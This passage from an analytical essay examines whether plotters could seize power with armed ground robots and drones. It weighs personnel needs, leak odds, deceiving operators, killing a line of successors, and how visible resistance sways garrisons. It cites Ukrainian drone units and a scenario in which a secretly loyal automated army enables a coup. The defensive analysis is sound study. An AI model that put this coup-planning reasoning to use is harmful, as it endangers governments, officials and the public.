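All three versions count people at the front, many of whom move to other jobs. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* describes assault soldiers becoming operators, engineers and technicians. RAND also says that remote control doesn't drastically reduce total personnel.

In *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026), Zinkevych says that destroying a dugout would take up to eight soldiers, whereas his unit sends two explosive robots. If the team sending the robots has three to five people, as the one the reporter watched did, this method needs at most three to five fewer people. The unit says it has replaced 6,000 people in this way. But eight people for each of its roughly 400 strikes would be 3,200, so the total must include other tasks or larger groups.

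Plotters who expect to win by morning could replace more people with armed robots than an army can in a long war. One armed robot does the work of a machine-gun crew of three or four, Zinkevych says in dev.ua's *50% of our unit's fighters are former SZChshnyky*. If the robot stands guard around the clock and its operators work eight-hour shifts, it needs three operators, which is at best one person fewer than the crew. Over one night it might need only one operator, which is two or three fewer.

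Replacing soldiers on a large scale would take a very large number of robots. A manufacturer told CEPA that Ukraine would need 150,000 to 200,000 ground robots a year to replace most soldiers in front-line positions, three or four times its production target for 2026. The manufacturer has a commercial interest in this estimate, but independent forecasts can also be unreliable. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay in the Texas National Security Review, cites a British intelligence analyst's incorrect 2017 prediction that the American military would have more combat robots than soldiers by 2025.

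### An old dispute about robot armies

In 2013 commenters on an internet forum argued about how few people a tyrant would need to run a robot army. One guessed that building it would take about 270,000 people, as many as Microsoft and Boeing employed together, or 0.22 per cent of the 120 million Americans fit for military service. Doubling that to cover maintenance and transport still gave less than half a per cent. She thought a tyrant could find that many willing people.

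Others replied that she should have compared the number with the armed forces, which have a few million members at most, and that nobody could pay or hide such a workforce. Her estimate was for an army able to subdue a whole country, so it has little bearing on a force of 400 machines in one capital.

The most useful objection in the dispute was that a machine may decide to kill without a person, but somebody still has to fuel it, load it and carry it to the right place. The commenter who raised it said that a Predator, a large American drone, needed more people than a fighter aircraft. Another commenter found figures of 168 support staff for the Predator and 100 for an F-16. A third pointed out that the Predator's staff kept it in the air for 24 hours, while an F-16 could stay up for only three or four. That is about seven people per hour in the air for the Predator and 25 to 33 for the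 F-16.

Both comparisons are correct, but plotters would care more about the number of people per machine than per flight hour, because they need all the machines ready at once. FPV drones are much simpler than Predators, but somebody still has to charge 300 batteries, attach 300 explosive charges and set the drones out for launch. At ten minutes per drone, that is 50 hours of work, or five hours for a team of ten.

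The commenters also disagreed about whether a tyrant could use the robots to frighten the staff into helping. A sceptic pointed out that the tyrant would have to order the staff to launch the drones that threatened them. The reply was that a small loyal group with a few drones could coerce a larger group, which could then run more drones. That might work after a coup, but plotters who tried it beforehand would have to threaten people who could still go to the police.

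### Jobs that need somebody in the building

Ukraine's robot assaults have usually ended with people entering the position. Melkozerova reports that when two Russians surrendered to NC13's robots in the summer of 2025, an infantry group was waiting 5 km away. Zinkevych says the infantry occupied the position within 15 minutes without firing a shot. Aerial drones had escorted the prisoners out, but a Ukrainian soldier still had to approach them as they lay on the ground. CEPA describes an assault near Kupiansk in February 2026 in which robots and drones cleared a strongpoint without any Ukrainian soldier entering the battlefield, but clearing a position by killing whoever is in it is easier than arresting them.

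| Task | What machines can do | Why plotters might still need people |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing obstacles | Blow a gap in a barricade | People can move furniture without destroying the stairs |
| Searching rooms | Look through open doors | Someone must check cupboards, locked rooms and identities |
| Making arrests | Threaten people and follow them | Someone must restrain and guard them |
| Recovering stuck machines | Tow some of them | Someone must free a wheel or change a battery |
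| Holding a building | Watch the entrances | Someone must recharge and reload the machines |

Guards and civilians can make most of these tasks harder. Barricades create work for people with tools, locked doors and undisclosed hiding places for people who can search, and stuck robots for technicians. In Ukraine, soldiers may have to walk several kilometres under the threat of FPV drones to recover a stranded robot, according to Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*. In a ministry, the plotters' technician would have to climb a staircase that the guards were watching.

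Assuming each of the six buildings in the reference case took ten people to search and hold, the plotters would need 60 people, or 180 to stay day and night in three shifts. A large ministry could take more. These 60 would matter more than 60 extra operators because they would have to face the guards and the crowd in person. They could be shot, or an appeal from the president could change their minds.

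Humanoid robots that could search rooms and handcuff people would remove this advantage, which is the guards' best hope of forcing the plotters to recruit. Forethought's scenario assumes such robots.

### More people, more leaks

A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose everyone who knows the plan has the same small chance of revealing it before the day, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is:

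| People who know | If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance | If each has a 1 in 100 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 80 | 8% | 55% |
| 140 | 13% | 76% |
| 400 | 33% | 98% |

If each plotter independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the plan, adding 60 people to search buildings to a plot of 80 operators raises the chance of a leak from 8 to 13 per cent. If each has a 1 per cent chance, it rises from 55 to 76 per cent. No one has measured the true chance per person, which would be lower among old friends and higher among hired strangers. Even a small group can leak, as the alleged drone plot against the White House did through one suspect's parents.

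The number of people who know about a coup can be much smaller than the number who take part. A commenter in 2013 suggested that the key question was how many workers would have to know the tyrant's true ambitions. Plotters could tell technicians that they were preparing an exercise, and tell operators that terrorists had taken the palace. Ground robot operators train for about six weeks at NC13's school, so plotters would have to recruit novices early and keep up the lie for weeks. Operators could also discover the lie during the coup, when their cameras showed them whom they were shooting at.

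Remote control also lets plotters look for helpers abroad. A technician told Washington Monthly that someone in New York could drive one of NC13's robots over Starlink. Foreign mercenaries would have sworn no oath to the country's constitution and would have no relatives in the crowd. But they might sell information about the plot, and the plotters would have to trust the satellite company not to cut them off.

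Recruiting more people can sometimes help a plot. Singh found that coups led from the top of the army succeed far more often than those led from the bottom, so a general who joined to supply 60 soldiers might also bring over other officers. The defences would then have turned a robotic coup into an ordinary military one that was more likely to succeed. This is probably the most serious weakness in the fourth step, which assumes that new recruits only add risk.

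### If the plotters only want to kill

Plotters could use explosives instead of recruiting more people. They could avoid searches and arrests by killing the country's leaders and leaving the buildings alone. In Forethought's scenario, drones do roughly this to key officials. Barricades would matter much less against such an attack, because a flying drone could get in through a window. The plotters could also use more force against whatever stopped them, by exploding a robot at each barricade or firing into a crowd instead of waiting for it to leave.

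Plotters who kill a president still have to get people to obey them. Most constitutions name a successor, and the plotters would have to reach everyone who could credibly speak for the old government. Suppose there are six such people and the plotters have an 80 per cent chance of killing each. If the attempts are independent, the chance of killing all six is only 26 per cent. A single attack might kill all six if they meet in one room, so the guards should keep some of them apart.

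*Ghost in the Machine* argues that an army that relies on machines can lack the control that only large numbers of foot soldiers can provide. The essay is about wars between states, whereas after a coup, the officials and soldiers already in place may run the country for the new rulers, as long as they believe the coup has succeeded. Plotters who kill the leaders therefore still need other people to obey them, but may not need to recruit those people beforehand.

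Heavy violence may frighten people into obeying, or it may persuade them that the plotters are weak, as Singh suggests. Neither effect has been tested with robots in a coup. A Ukrainian special forces soldier told CEPA that a robot with a machine gun is probably more intimidating than an infantryman in many situations, because soldiers understand how to fight another human. He sees this as an attacker, though, and palace guards behind thick walls might react differently.

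### What wavering units see

The plotters might also win before anyone resists. Davidson told Filan, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that a tenth of an automated army would be enough if it were secretly loyal to the plotters and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The plotters would not need more machines or people, because nobody would be destroying their machines. Guards with shotguns and shutters might then be the only visible opposition.

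That opposition could matter even if it lost. Suppose the commander of a distant garrison hears the plotters' broadcast and thinks they have a 60 per cent chance of winning. Two hours later, the commander sees live pictures of guards still shooting down drones. If such pictures are three times as likely in a coup that fails as in one that succeeds, the odds of success fall from 3:2 to 1:2, or a 33 per cent chance. A commander who wants to be on the winning side now has a reason to wait.

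Other commanders are watching the same pictures, and each knows that the others are. In a simple example with ten garrisons, the first will join the coup if the plotters seem to hold the palace, the second once one garrison has joined, the third once two have, and so on. All ten will eventually join unless the pictures make the first hold back, in which case none will. Real commanders are less orderly than this, but the example shows how one visible failure could lose the plotters the support of many garrisons as well as the machines.

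For this to work, people have to see the machines fail. A drone hanging in a net outside the president's window might change people's expectations, but one that crashes unseen in a closed courtyard won't. The guards therefore need a camera as well as their wired line. Plotters can publish footage too, and a video of a robot driving through the palace gates could undo the effect of two hours of successful defence.

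Plotters who use robots might still lose operators to desertion. If a plot needs 400 operators, any of them could quit, and many will be able to talk to people outside the plot by phone. A plot with 80 operators has fewer people to lose, but each one who quits stops up to five machines. If the machines are fully autonomous, the plotters could lose most of their helpers after the launch and still have a force in the street.

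### Shooting at machines

Soldiers often avoid resisting a coup because they don't want to kill fellow soldiers. Niger's army command said it backed the plotters in 2023 to avoid a bloodbath. A guard who destroys a robot kills nobody, so a loyal commander can order the guards to open fire sooner and with less fear that they will refuse. Officers elsewhere would also have one less reason to stay out of the fight.

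There is no direct evidence that guards would shoot robots more readily than colleagues, because no guard has yet faced that choice in a coup. Ukrainian and Russian soldiers routinely shoot at robots, but they also shoot at each other, so their behaviour doesn't show what guards reluctant to shoot a colleague would do. Fear might outweigh the relief of not having to shoot a person, since a robot can keep advancing under fire that would make a person take cover.

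The plotters would also find it easier to lose machines than people. After NC13's three robots blew up, the officer in charge of the unit's explosive robots told Washington Monthly, "We can afford to lose them." Plotters who would hesitate to send 100 soldiers against a defended door might send 100 robots without much thought. The plotters could make the guards hesitate again by putting a few soldiers among the robots, but they would first have to recruit those soldiers.
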